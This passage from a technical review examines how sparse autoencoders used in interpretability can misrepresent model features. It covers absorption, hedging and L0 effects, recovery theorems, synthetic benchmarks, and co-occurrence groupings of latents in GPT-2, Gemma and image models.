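All four dictionaries rebuild every token exactly. The costs assume decoder directions of length one. For μ = 1, 0 and −0.5, the firing counts are identical, but the "short" latent subtracts the parent's direction in one case and adds half of it in another. Steering with this latent could therefore push the model away from S-words or towards them, depending on μ.

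Firing statistics therefore can't identify the model's own directions. Correlating the latents' strengths would distinguish the four dictionaries, but it wouldn't show which one has those directions, since all four describe the same activation vectors. The L1 penalty favours one of them, but only because its latents' strengths have the smallest sum.

### How rarely features must meet

Mathematicians who study when a dictionary can recover the true features usually assume that such features exist and that activations are sums of their directions. Even under these assumptions, good reconstruction does not guarantee that the dictionary has recovered the true features. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, show that a dictionary with more latents than features can reach zero loss in many ways, some of which recover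 no true feature. They also show that parent-child structure produces absorption patterns that are partial minima, meaning that no small change to the encoder alone or the decoder alone would lower the loss.

Their analysis approximates the loss using only inputs with a single active feature. The approximation is good when each feature is extremely rare, but it leaves out most of what happens when features occur together. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also proves recovery for extremely sparse features. It suggests that specialised features absorb general ones partly because features that don't overlap are easier to recover.

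Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, state explicitly how much overlap their proof allows. Here n is the number of true features in the layer, which is generally unknown. They measure co-occurrence by

$$\rho_2 = \max_{i \neq j} \frac{\text{inputs containing both } i \text{ and } j}{\text{inputs containing } i}$$

This is the largest conditional probability P(j | i) over all pairs of true features. The proof needs ρ₂ to be far below 1/√n, along with four other conditions:

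- Each activation vector is exactly a sum of feature directions with non-negative strengths.
- The number of features on any one input stays below a fixed limit as n grows.
- A feature's average strength, when it is present, is not vanishingly small.
- The feature directions are nearly at right angles to one another.

By the theorem, any other decomposition that satisfies these conditions has nearly the same directions, except that it may split a feature into several.

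The threshold is strict, at 0.0625 for 256 features and 0.0078 for 16,384. A parent and child have a ρ₂ of 1, because every input with the child also contains the parent. Even independent features can break the condition, since P(j | i) is then the frequency of j. With 16,384 features, a feature present on 1% of tokens would be too common.

Chen and colleagues simulated 256 features in 48 dimensions and found that the share recovered fell sharply as ρ₂ approached 0.0625. They also prove that a simplified version of their training method recovers the features if the feature directions are drawn at random, the network is wide enough, the firing threshold is suitable and the features have similar frequencies. These conditions are sufficient but may not be necessary, so a dictionary could still recover features that occur together more often.

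### Recovery when features sometimes separate

Peng and colleagues allow much more overlap. They too assume that activations are exact sums of feature directions, a strict form of what researchers call the linear representation hypothesis:

$$f(x) = A\,z(x)$$

Here f(x) is the activation vector for input x, the M columns of A are feature directions of length one, and z(x) lists the features' strengths. The strengths are non-negative and at most K of them are above zero. The directions must also satisfy

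$$\|Av\| \geq \gamma\,\|v\|$$

for some fixed γ > 0 and every v with at most 2K non-zero entries. This ensures that two different codes, each with at most K active features, never produce the same activation vector.

The theorems place the same requirement on the learned dictionary. This requirement excludes exact duplicates, because equal and opposite strengths on two identical directions would cancel to zero. When K is at least 2, it also excludes a dictionary with latents for "S", "capital" and their exact sum. Since the theorems exclude these faults by assumption, they can't show that training avoids them.

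#### The uniqueness theorem

The uniqueness theorem concerns dictionaries that rebuild every activation exactly. It assumes that the features are "K-rich", meaning that every set of K features occurs together, with strengths varied enough that no finite number of lower-dimensional spaces could contain them. Suppose a rival dictionary has m latents, at most k of them active at once. It must be the true dictionary, apart from the order of its latents, if any one of these holds:

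- m = M and k = K
- k < K
- m < M and k < 2K

A smaller exact dictionary therefore needs at least twice as many active latents on some inputs. However, K-richness rules out hierarchies, because some sets of K features include "is the word *short*" without "starts with S", and no input can contain such a set.

#### The recovery principle

Real dictionaries are inexact and probably have fewer latents than the model has features. The recovery principle covers a dictionary with m < M latents, at most K of them active, whose reconstruction error is within a constant factor of the best possible. It makes three assumptions about the data:

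- Exactly K features are active on every input.
- For every pair, P(j absent | i present) is at least some fixed ρ > 0.
- Given which features are active, their strengths range over all values between 0 and 1, with a joint probability density that has fixed upper and lower limits.

Order the features from most to least common, and let p_(j) be the frequency of the j-th. The total frequency of the features beyond the m most common is

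$$T(m) = \sum_{j=m+1}^{M} p_{(j)}$$

The dictionary recovers feature i whenever

$$p_i \geq C\,T(m)$$

C is a constant that doesn't depend on m or M. Recovery means that some latent has nearly the same direction as the feature and, above a suitable threshold, fires on nearly the same inputs. Wider dictionaries have a smaller T(m), so they should keep the common features and add rarer ones.

Peng and colleagues explain why occasional separation is enough by imagining someone who usually sees a tree beside a sidewalk and coins the word "sidewalktree". That person would need another word for "no sidewalk" to describe a tree on its own, so "sidewalktree" has no advantage over the separate words "sidewalk" and "tree".

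If one feature accompanies another 90% of the time, the pair satisfies the separation condition with ρ = 0.1, even though that conditional probability is more than 100 times Chen and colleagues' threshold for 16,384 features. But less separation weakens the guarantee, because C in the proof grows at least in proportion to 1/ρ. If a feature's frequency is inversely proportional to the square of its rank, the number of features the guarantee covers grows only with the square root of m. Peng and colleagues' simulations recovered far more features than the guarantee covers.

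#### The hierarchical version

A parent and child break the separation condition, since the parent is never absent when the child is present. The hierarchical version replaces it with a specific structure:

- The features form N families, each with one parent and two children, so M = 3N.
- Every input has exactly L active families, and each contributes its parent and exactly one child, so K = 2L.
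- When one family is active, any other given family is absent with probability at least ρ.
- Whichever families are active, each child of an active family has at least a fixed probability of being the one chosen.
- The strengths of all K active features vary as in the recovery principle.

If p_i is now the frequency of family i and T adds up the frequencies of the rarer families, a dictionary recovers the firings of the parent and both children when

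$$p_i \geq C\,T(\lfloor m/3 \rfloor)$$

The division by three is there because each family needs three latents. The theorem guarantees only when latents fire, because the identity above lets their directions vary. In this structure a parent never appears without one of its two children, so "starts with S" would fit only if all S-words other than "short" shared a second child feature.

#### Why absorption and recovery can both be optimal

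This result differs from what Chanin and colleagues proved because the two rest on different assumptions. In the proof, the parent and child always have strength 1, so every token with both has the same vector, *s* + *t*, and one latent can reconstruct it. Peng and colleagues let the two strengths vary separately, so the vectors spread over a plane and one latent can't reconstruct them all. Their objective also doesn't penalize using all K latents, so replacing two active latents with one doesn't directly improve it.

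Whether absorption is advantageous thus depends on how freely the strengths vary and whether the dictionary has enough active latents. Peng and colleagues illustrate the effect of width with "pet", "dog" and "cat". With one latent, the dictionary learns a general pet latent. With two, it learns "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", and no latent fires on all pets. With three, it can learn all three features separately. Too low a limit on active latents can also remove the general latent. They predict from this explanation that a parent latent lost at medium width should return in a wider dictionary, and they test this on text-embedding models.

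They verified the theorems with Lean, a computer proof checker. What remains uncertain is whether language models satisfy the assumptions.

### When children merge into one direction

The examples so far have at most one active child per parent. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, ask what happens when several children of the same parent are active at once. Each child has the direction

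$$u_i = v + \alpha\,r_i$$

where v is the parent's direction, shared by the whole family, and r_i is specific to the child. All these directions have length one and are at right angles to one another, and α sets how distinctive the children are. When k children are active, the activation vector is the sum of their directions, k*v* plus the k specific parts.

The loss is the squared reconstruction error plus λ for each active latent. A dictionary with one latent per child rebuilds the vector exactly and costs λk. A dictionary with only the parent's direction costs λ for its one latent and α²k for the specific parts it misses. The parent-only dictionary is at least as cheap when

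$$\lambda \geq \lambda_c = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

For α = 0.5, the boundary is 0.5 when two children are active and 0.3125 when five are:

| Active children | Boundary λ_c | Cost with child latents at λ = 0.4 | Cost with parent only at λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.3125 | 2.00 | 1.65 |

At a penalty of 0.4, keeping separate latents gives a lower loss when two children are active, but merging them gives a lower loss when five are. With only one active child, the child latent gives the lower loss at any penalty. Features in a family are therefore more likely to merge when more of them occur together. After a merger, the dictionary has only one latent for the family, so there is no pair whose co-occurrence can be counted.

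Zhang and colleagues use "absorption" for this merging, in which the general direction survives and the specific latents disappear. That is nearly the reverse of the usual definition, which Chanin and colleagues use, where the specific latent survives and the general one has gaps. The child latents below the boundary look more like absorption in the usual sense, since each writes the parent's direction along with its own, as the absorbing "short" latent does. Zhang and colleagues state that their boundary doesn't predict the gaps that Chanin and colleagues measured.

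The formula is also limited to comparing two kinds of dictionary at a fixed number of active children, and it assumes an explicit penalty for each active latent, which a TopK SAE doesn't have. Zhang and colleagues did consider mixtures of the parent's direction with some of the specific ones, and found that none beats both pure dictionaries at the same penalty.

### What activations leave undecided

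If two features always occur together in the data, a dictionary can't separate them using the activations alone. If their strengths are also proportional, the data contain only one direction, the weighted sum of the two. If their strengths vary separately, the activation vectors fill a wedge between the two directions. Any wider wedge that encloses this one in the same plane also contains those vectors, and latents along its edges would fire on exactly the same tokens. Peng and colleagues therefore present their separation condition as a requirement on the data. More text of the same kind could not separate the features, but text in which one appears without the other could.

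The recovery theorems also assume much of what researchers want to find out. Both Chen et al. and Peng et al. assume that the model's activations are exact sums of a few feature directions. Some researchers have instead found representations that look like curves or surfaces. Peng et al. argue that ordinary linear features with correlated strengths can produce such shapes. If they are right, a group of latents that fire together could be separate features or pieces of one curved representation, and its co-occurrence counts might look the same either way. Dorrell's condition doesn't need the linear assumption, but it describes only what an optimal dictionary looks like, regardless of which variables the model uses.

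## Experiments on synthetic data with known features

Synthetic data lets researchers check a dictionary against a known list of features, which nobody has for a language model. They pick a direction for each feature, decide how often it is present and which features accompany it, and add up the directions of the features present to make each artificial activation vector. After training an SAE on these vectors, they know which feature each latent should match and when it should fire.

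### A nested pair among four features

"A is for Absorption", the paper that first described absorption, also includes a very small model of it. The model has four features, whose directions are orthogonal unit vectors in a 50-dimensional space. The first feature is present on 25% of inputs and the other three on 5% each, always at strength 1. The SAE has four latents and an L1 penalty.

When the four features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them, with one latent per feature. The researchers then made the second feature a child of the first, so that it occurred only when the first was present, still on 5% of inputs. The SAE still recovered the two independent features. The parent latent kept the correct decoder direction but stopped firing whenever the child was present, and the child latent's decoder direction combined the directions of both features. On inputs with both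 features, the child latent fired at 1.42, almost exactly the √2 that the analytic loss argument gives for full absorption with unit-length decoder directions.

The researchers did not report phi, but the published firing rates are enough to calculate it. For the true features,

$$\phi = \frac{0.05 - 0.25 \times 0.05}{\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75 \times 0.05 \times 0.95}} = \frac{0.0375}{0.0944} = 0.40$$

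The parent latent fires only on the 20% of inputs that contain the parent alone, so for the learned latents,

$$\phi = \frac{0 - 0.20 \times 0.05}{\sqrt{0.20 \times 0.80 \times 0.05 \times 0.95}} = \frac{-0.0100}{0.0872} = -0.11$$

A strong positive association between the features has become a negative one between the latents. In this model phi would reveal the fault, because the other five pairs of latents are independent and have a phi of about zero. This works only because no two features are mutually exclusive, since mutual exclusion would also make phi negative.

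Absorption still occurred when the researchers represented ten features in nine dimensions, which gave each pair of feature directions a cosine similarity of roughly 0.1 or −0.1.

### Variable strengths and imperfect nesting

Real features probably vary in strength, so the researchers let the parent's strength vary around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, which produced partial absorption. The child latent added a fixed amount of the parent's direction whatever the parent's strength, and the parent latent made up the difference by firing weakly. When both features had strength 1, the parent latent fired at 0.20. It fired at 0.10 when the parent's strength was 0.90, and not at all when that strength was 0.75.

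These examples fit a parent latent that fires at the parent's strength minus 0.8 when the child is present. If the strengths are normally distributed, the latent would be silent on only about 2% of inputs with both features. Phi would be about 0.39, nearly the true value, while the correlation of activation strengths would be about −0.02. Someone who saw only phi might infer a clean parent and child, and someone who saw only the correlation might infer two unrelated latents, so one would have to compare the two to suspect absorption.

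A variation of 10% was evidently too little to restore a clean parent latent, at least with an L1 penalty. Peng and colleagues' recovery theorem assumes far more variation.

The researchers also tried a child that appeared without its parent 5% of the time. With an L1 coefficient of 0.005, both latents fired on inputs with both features, though the parent latent fired at only 0.61. With a coefficient of 0.02, the parent latent did not fire on those inputs. If the features' overall rates stayed at 25% and 5%, the latents' phi fell from 0.37 to −0.12. The features' own phi was 0.37 in both cases, so the change in co-occurrence came entirely from the training penalty.

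### Latents for combinations

Negative phi can also arise between latents for independent features. In another experiment, the researchers gave an SAE eight latents for four independent features, each present on 20% of inputs. Two of the four spare latents died (stopped firing), and one duplicated another latent. The last represented the first two features together, firing in place of their separate latents when both features were present. The separate latents therefore each fired on 16% of inputs and never together. Their phi works out at −0.19, which is more negative than for the absorbed pair, although neither feature implies the other.

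Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, found such combinations in SAEs with no spare latents. Each input had two features, analogous to one of two colours and one of two shapes, and all four pairs were equally common. A small network compressed these inputs into two dimensions, and they trained SAEs on the compressed vectors. The SAEs mostly learned one latent for each colour-shape pair. When the colour and shape features on an input always had equal strength, only one of five training runs found any true feature. Letting the strengths vary independently made the SAEs learn the combinations more cleanly.

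If each combined latent fires only on its own pair, any two of them have a phi of −0.33. Among the true features, phi is 0 between any colour and any shape, and −1 between the two colours or the two shapes. Anyone relying on the latents' firings would find four mutually exclusive categories and miss the two independent sets, colours and shapes.

Anders and colleagues concede that if features never appear alone, the combinations are a more natural description of the data, so they repeated the experiment with 75% of inputs containing a single feature. The SAEs found true features more often, but still not reliably. Two sets of two features are an unusual case, however, because they form as many pairs as there are features. Two sets of ten would form 100 pairs from 20 features, and Anders and colleagues expect SAEs to recover the features once each pair is rare enough.

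### Tied weights

Because absorption requires a latent's encoder and decoder directions to differ, the work on the four-feature model also included tests of tied weights, which force each latent to use the same direction for both. The tied SAE recovered the parent and child perfectly. It also recovered the ten features in nine dimensions, though with some reconstruction error. With eight latents for four features, it learned the four features and the spare latents died, even when one feature was the parent of two others.

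Tied SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B still showed something like absorption. To see how this could happen, the researchers built a model with 20 features and only five latents. When the features were independent, the tied SAE recovered the five that mattered most for reconstruction. The researchers then made a feature that had no latent of its own co-occur with two of those five. The latent for each of the two took on part of the extra feature's direction and a negative part of the other's. Tying the weights, which had prevented absorption when there were enough latents, did not prevent this kind of mixing when there were too few.

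### Feature hedging in narrow dictionaries

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, gave this mixing its name and reduced it to an SAE with one latent for two features. The first feature was present on 25% of inputs, and they varied how the second depended on it:

| Relation | Second feature present when the first is | Second feature present when the first is not | What the latent learned |
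|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 20% | The first feature |
| Parent and child | 20% | Never | The first plus part of the second |
| Positive correlation | 20% | 10% | The first plus part of the second, if the L1 penalty was low |
| Negative correlation | 10% | 20% | The first minus part of the second |

The cause is the reconstruction error. In the parent-child case, let a fraction *a* of inputs contain only the parent and a fraction *b* contain both features. Suppose the latent uses one direction of length one for encoding and decoding, at an angle θ from the parent's direction towards the child's. Ignoring offsets and the sparsity penalty, the reconstruction error is lowest when the latent captures as much of the inputs' squared length as possible:

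$$a\cos^2\theta + b\,(\cos\theta + \sin\theta)^2$$

The maximum is at

$$\tan 2\theta = \frac{2b}{a}$$

For the experiment's values, *a* = 0.20 and *b* = 0.05, the best angle θ is about 13°, and the latent contains 0.24 times as much of the child's direction as of the parent's. In the trained latent, this ratio was about 0.25. The best angle is zero only if the child never occurs.

A hedged parent latent fires on exactly the right inputs, because the child feature never appears without the parent. Only the latent's direction is wrong. The child has no latent of its own, so there is no pair of latents whose co-occurrences can be counted.

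More width removes hedging. When Chanin and colleagues gave the SAE a second latent, it recovered both features exactly for the positive and negative correlations, even with the low L1 penalty. For a parent and child, however, the second latent leads to absorption instead. Their comparison of the two faults, with a last row added for co-occurrence, comes to this:

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
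| Relation between features | One implies the other | Any correlation |
| Latents available | One for each feature | Too few |
| Cause | Sparsity penalty | Reconstruction error |
| Location of the error | Parent's encoder and child's decoder | Encoder and decoder of the same latent |
| Effect of more width | Tends to get worse | Gets better |
| Trace in firing counts | Parent and child latents that rarely fire together | Often none |

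They also looked for hedging in language models by adding 64 latents to a trained SAE and continuing to train it alongside an unextended copy. If the old latents had been hedging, this training should remove the new latents' directions from them. The old decoder directions did shift more along the new ones than along random directions. In Gemma 2 2B the effect was much larger in dictionaries with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it was still present at 65,536, the widest they tried. In one case, a new latent fired on links to stylesheets in web pages, and the old latent that lost most of this direction represented "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly for such links.

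Absorption and hedging respond to width in opposite ways, so researchers can't avoid both just by choosing a width. The same conflict occurs within a single Matryoshka SAE, where nested groups of latents must each reconstruct the input without the latents outside the group. This discourages gaps in the general latents, but the innermost groups hedge because they are in effect narrow dictionaries. In a model with one parent and three equally common children, Chanin and colleagues found a weight for the inner group's loss at which the two errors nearly cancelled. When the children occurred with the parent 2%, 20% and 50% of the time, no single weight worked for all three. The best compromise left slight absorption of the rarest child and slight hedging of the most common.

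### Too few active latents

A dictionary can have enough latents but activate too few of them at once. The smallest model in *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) has five features in 20 dimensions. Each feature is present on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 is 2. One feature has a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which are uncorrelated with one another.

A BatchTopK SAE with five latents and an L0 of 2 recovered the features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then started an SAE from the correct solution but trained it with an L0 of 1.8, which is possible because BatchTopK fixes only the average number of active latents. Training moved the SAE away from this solution. The latents for the four other features each mixed in a positive component of the shared feature, but did not mix with one another. With a correlation of −0.4, the component was negative. Across correlations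 from −0.5 to 0.5, the mixing had the same sign as the correlation and grew with its magnitude, with no mixing at zero. The mixing also grew as L0 fell to 1.7, and below that the latents barely resembled the features.

When too few latents are allowed to fire, the wrong latents give a better reconstruction than the correct ones. In a larger model with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, an SAE trained with an L0 of 5 had a mean squared error of 2.73, while the correct dictionary, limited to five active latents, had an error of 4.88. When a feature is present but its latent is not among those allowed to fire, other latents that contain some of its direction can partly reconstruct it.

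Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that the correct dictionary is not a local optimum when L0 is too low, but their proof doesn't explain the sign of the mixing. It covers SAEs without offsets, where adding a positive part of any feature that is sometimes present but left out to a latent improves reconstruction, even if the two features are independent or negatively correlated. The SAEs in their experiments had offsets, which can supply the average amount of a missing feature, as happened with the independent feature in the hedging experiment. Mixing then improves reconstruction only by matching departures from that average, which probably explains why the sign of the mixing followed the correlation.

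Because shared components make decoder directions more alike, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose choosing L0 by the average absolute cosine similarity between them:

$$c_{dec} = \frac{2}{h(h-1)} \sum_{i<j} \left|\cos(d_i, d_j)\right|$$

Here h is the number of latents and d_i is the decoder direction of latent i. One trains SAEs at a range of L0 values and looks for the lowest c_dec. In the 50-feature model, c_dec was lowest at the true L0 of 11. For an SAE with only 25 latents, it was lowest near 7.6, the L0 of the 25 most common features. That SAE's latents still showed hedging at this L0, so a minimum in c_dec doesn't guarantee correct latents.

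Two of the earlier experiments also produced wrong dictionaries that c_dec would not detect. In one, the five tied latents that had mixed in an extra feature were still at right angles to one another. In the other, Anders and colleagues' combined latents were arranged like the true features but rotated by 45°, so c_dec was the same for both. Adding a penalty on cosine similarity to the training loss did not help in that experiment.

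In language models, the diagnostic is more useful for ruling out an L0 that is too low than for finding the best one. For some layers of Gemma 2 2B, c_dec was nearly flat over a wide range of L0 but rose sharply below about 200. Small groups of latents were also best at detecting labelled concepts near that point. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. If that is too low, their co-occurrence counts omit firings that should have occurred, and part of the correlation between features is in the decoder directions instead.

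### A benchmark with 16,384 features

These models have at most 50 features, and each isolates one fault. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) combines their complications in a standard test with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Of these features, 10,880 belong to 128 family trees, in which a child can be present only when its parent is, and siblings are never present together. Weak random correlations connect features across the whole set, and an average input contains about 34 features. The SAEs have only 4,096 latents because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso assume that dictionaries for language models also have fewer latents than there are features.

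The benchmark treats each latent as a detector for the feature closest to it in direction. The latent's F1 score combines precision (the share of its firings that are correct) and recall (the share of the feature's occurrences on which it fires). The best SAEs were Matryoshka SAEs, which reached an F1 of about 0.88. Linear classifiers trained with labels averaged 0.97 on the 4,096 most common features, so the activations contained the information needed to detect those features. A higher L0 improved recall but worsened precision. Stronger correlations between features generally improved reconstruction but slightly lowered F1, as one would expect if latents were mixing correlated features.

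An F1 of 0.88 is an average over latents, so it doesn't show how much of the shortfall comes from absorption and how much from hedging. But the benchmark records every true firing, so it could test co-occurrence statistics directly. A researcher could list the pairs of latents with the most negative association and count how many involve a parent and child. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) used the benchmark to check other measures against the true features. One measure scores how well switching off latents removes an unwanted association from a classifier. When many latents were switched off, its scores were negatively correlated with the SAEs' true quality. None of these synthetic studies tested phi or Jaccard similarity in this way.

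### From synthetic features to language models

Most of the small experiments begin with a dictionary whose latents roughly match the features, and then disturb it. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, found that training does not always produce such a dictionary. The data contained 256 features in 64 dimensions, grouped in pairs, and the settings ranged from all pairs independent to all pairs nested. None of the 3,500 SAEs Plascencia trained recovered all the features, though 1,100 of them had too few latents to do so. None contained a latent that clearly merged two features, as an absorbing child latent would.

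In the 200 runs that Plascencia examined most closely, reconstruction was nearly perfect. But the typical feature had a cosine similarity of only 0.47 to 0.73 with its best-matching latent, and the latents fired 10 to 28 times as densely as the features. Doubling the training time for one setting had almost no effect, and nesting more of the pairs didn't help either. Co-occurrence counts from such a dictionary would measure overlaps among latents that match no feature well, so they couldn't be used to identify a parent or a child.

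This result may be specific to the SAE and the data. Plascencia used only a basic ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty, whereas Korznikov and colleagues succeeded with a TopK SAE when all features were equally common. Nesting also made the child features rarer in Plascencia's data, which could hide the effect of nesting. But absorption in a four-feature model does not guarantee that the same process dominates in a large dictionary.

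The direction of an effect seems to transfer from synthetic data to language models better than its size does. Hedging falls with width in both synthetic data and Gemma 2 2B, and c_dec rises when L0 is low in both. The penalty at which absorption starts, the width that eliminates hedging and the best L0 all depend on how many features there are, how often each is present and how they are correlated, none of which is known for a language model. A dictionary may also have too few latents for one group of features and more than enough for another, so it could show hedging in the first group and absorption in the second.

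All of these experiments also build activations by adding up fixed directions, which some features of language models may not have. For this reason, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso treat their benchmark as a minimum requirement. An SAE that fails when its assumptions hold exactly is unlikely to work on a real model, but one that succeeds could still fail there. The same applies to co-occurrence statistics. Even in models with eight latents or fewer, a negative phi can come from absorption, from a separate latent for a combination of independent features, or from features that exclude each other. A language model's dictionary can contain all three, and there is no list of true features to tell them apart.

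## Groups of co-occurring latents within one dictionary

Researchers can group the latents in a language model's dictionary by how often each pair fires together, even without a list of true features. Clarke and colleagues did this in 2024 for GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. Many of their groups are easy to describe, but it is harder to tell why the latents in a group fire together.

### From pairs to groups

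Their method has four steps:

1. They run text through the model and record which latents fire on each token, ignoring weak activations.
2. They calculate the Jaccard similarity of every pair and build a network in which the latents are points and the similarities are the weights of the links between them.
3. They delete the weakest links, using a binary search to find a cutoff at which the largest connected group has at most 200 latents.
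4. For each group, they collect text on which its latents fire. Each token then has a short list of numbers, the strengths of the group's latents. Principal component analysis finds the few directions along which these lists vary most, which lets the researchers plot the tokens on a page.

They applied this to seven dictionaries for the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with widths doubling from 768 to 49,152, and to several dictionaries for Gemma. Most latents had no links left.

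The cutoff in the third step keeps the groups small enough to read. It isn't a test of significance, so an isolated latent may still fire with others more often than expected by chance. Two latents in the same group may never fire together if both are linked to a third.

### Quantities, weekdays and "how"

One group in a Gemma dictionary of about 16,000 latents fires on the word "of" in expressions of quantity. A central latent, which looks like a "one of" latent when viewed alone, is active in every case. Others fire on "some of", on "all of", and on "one of" followed by a number, as in "one of five members". The "some of" and "all of" latents fire together on phrases with intermediate meanings, such as "most of". The phrase tends to be "many of" when the "some of" latent is stronger and "almost all of" when the "all of" latent is stronger. Clarke and colleagues call this composition, because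 the meaning of the mixture follows from the meanings of its parts.

A group of latents in the first layer of GPT-2 Small has one latent for each day of the week and an eighth that fires alongside any of those seven when the token has no space in front of it ("Monday" as opposed to " Monday"). The eighth fires mainly on Tuesdays, so someone who inspected latents one at a time might report it as a duplicate of the Tuesday latent. Its co-occurrence with all seven day latents is evidence that it isn't one.

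The third example is a GPT-2 group for the word "how". Different latents fire when "how" expresses degree ("how difficult this issue is"), expresses manner, or introduces a question ("How did you guys meet?"). Several fire at once on ambiguous phrases such as "how I train you", which might be part of a question or a statement. From reading the examples, Clarke and colleagues suggest that the model is weighing the possible meanings, and that the relative strengths of the latents could serve as a measure of its uncertainty.

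These groups are examples of what can happen and don't show how often it does. For Gemma, the researchers searched groups of five to seven latents for interpretable cases, and they found Gemma's groups generally less interpretable than GPT-2's.

### Two readings of the effect of width

As the GPT-2 dictionaries grew wider, latents fired together less often and the groups became smaller. The share of latents that belonged to any group also fell, then levelled off.

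Part of this follows from the number of possible pairs. About 30 latents fire on each token in the wider dictionaries, which makes 435 pairs. A dictionary of 24,576 latents has 302 million possible pairs and one of 49,152 has 1.2 billion, so the average pair must fire together about a quarter as often in the wider one. The limit of 200 latents per group also affects the comparison, because it allows a group to contain 26% of the narrowest dictionary but only 0.4% of the widest. The researchers also search for a new cutoff for each dictionary, so groups at different widths needn't reflect the same degree of similarity.

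Comparing co-occurrence with chance is more informative. Clarke and colleagues found that many pairs of latents fire together less often than chance predicts and some fire together more often, but that the second kind became less common as width grew. They find this reassuring because a latent that fires independently of the others can be interpreted on its own.

The same fall would occur if splitting and absorption made latents mutually exclusive. Jaccard similarity is close to zero for two independent rare latents and exactly zero for two that never fire together, so both kinds of pair lose their links and their latents can end up isolated. Clarke and colleagues note that composition can have this effect too, since a wider dictionary may replace separate latents for "red" and "circle" with a single one for "red circle".

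Counting the pairs that fire together less often than chance could help to decide whether latents become independent or exclusive as width grows. Such pairs should disappear if latents become independent and grow more common if they become exclusive. But they are hard to detect in a wide dictionary. Clarke and colleagues used about 2 million tokens to measure how many latents fire at once. In a sample of that size, two latents of average frequency in the widest dictionary would fire together only 0.8 times on average by chance, so a count of zero would be very weak evidence that they fire together less often than chance.

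Some of their observations do favour the second reading. GPT-2 has a group for the months, like the one for weekdays, but it lacks May, whose latent is isolated. Nothing about May suggests that the model treats it as independent of the other months, though the word's other meanings might explain part of the difference.

The number of latents allowed to be active also affects group size. In Gemma, dictionaries with a lower L0 had smaller groups. When L0 was 22 instead of about 80, the group for "of" separated into more distinct categories, with less mixing. Both dictionaries describe the same layer of the same model, so this difference comes from the dictionary. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* similarly reports more absorption of first letters in wider and sparser dictionaries. Latents may well become more independent as dictionaries get wider,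 but smaller groups alone are not enough to show this.

### Co-occurrence and decoder directions

If latents that fire together also have similar decoder directions, that would be a second sign that a group is more than an artifact of counting. Li and colleagues tested this on a Gemma 2 2B dictionary with about 16,000 latents. They counted firings in up to four 256-token blocks from each of 50,000 documents, then used only these counts to divide all the latents into a few large groups, which they call lobes.

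With two groups, one contained latents for code and mathematics and the other contained latents for English text. With three, the English group split roughly into latents for short messages and dialogue and latents for long scientific papers. The code and mathematics group appeared with all five measures of co-occurrence.

The groups based on phi matched the decoder directions best, and the researchers tested this match in two ways. First, they grouped the latents again by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions and calculated the mutual information between the two groupings. It was 954 standard deviations above the value for shuffled labels. Second, they trained a simple classifier to predict a latent's co-occurrence group from its decoder direction, which beat the same test on random directions by 74 standard deviations. These figures rule out coincidence, but they don't measure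 how close the match is, because with so many latents even a loose match would lie many standard deviations from chance.

The match also concerns broad subjects, such as code. Code may shift the model's activation vectors in a common direction, and the decoder directions of latents that fire only on code could each include some of that shift. Those decoder directions would then be closer together even if the model used the latents for unrelated purposes.

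Two latents can have similar directions but rarely fire together, as happens under absorption. Clarke and colleagues found a possible case in Gemma, where a group of latents responded to the number words from "two" to "ten", but not to "one". They trained a classifier to find the direction that distinguishes number words from other text. The latent closest to that direction fires most strongly on "one" and hardly ever fires with the group. They suggest that absorption may be responsible. The co-occurrence network alone would have shown this latent as isolated, and connecting it to the group required a direction learned from labelled text.

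### Hierarchies without labels

A group can also be hierarchical, with a frequent parent latent that represents a broad concept and several rarer child latents that represent more specific versions of it. O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) call such a group a feature family in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained SAEs on embeddings of about 425,000 astronomy and computer science abstracts. Each embedding is a single vector that summarises a whole abstract, so two latents co-occur when they fire on the same abstract. To build a family, the researchers connected latents whose normalised co-occurrence was above 0.1.

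The latents in a family all belong to one dictionary, so a family is evidence that the general latent has survived alongside the specific ones, at least on some inputs. But an abstract usually covers several subjects, and two latents may fire together because researchers often combine the subjects they represent in a paper. The parent would then represent a common topic, and the child a rarer topic that often accompanies it rather than a subtype of it.

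#### Hierarchies in image models

Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, used a stricter rule. They trained six kinds of SAE, with about 6,100 latents each, on the internal representations of image models, including CLIP, which learned from pictures and their captions. They link a parent i to a child j when the following score reaches 0.9:

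$$C_{ij} = \frac{\sum_{x:\ i \text{ and } j \text{ fire}} f_j(x)}{\sum_{x} f_j(x)}$$

Here f_j(x) is the child's strength on input x. The score is the conditional probability P(i | j), with more weight on inputs where the child fires strongly. The researchers also remove small fragments of the network, latents that fire on fewer than 20 of 500,000 images, and any parent whose children make up more than 5% of the dictionary, since many such parents fire on almost every image.

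For CLIP, about a third of an ordinary TopK SAE's latents formed a hierarchy, nearly all on two levels. Parents were generally broader than their children, and children of the same parent tended to be similar. However, parents' and children's firing strengths did not agree well. Every kind of SAE had many families in which the parent fired more weakly as its children fired more strongly, which Grandien and colleagues call soft absorption.

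These hierarchies can't include cases of full absorption. A parent that is inactive on most of its child's inputs scores far below 0.9, so the rule never links the two. Any hierarchy that requires a parent to be active on nearly all of its child's inputs will omit the pairs with the most severe absorption.

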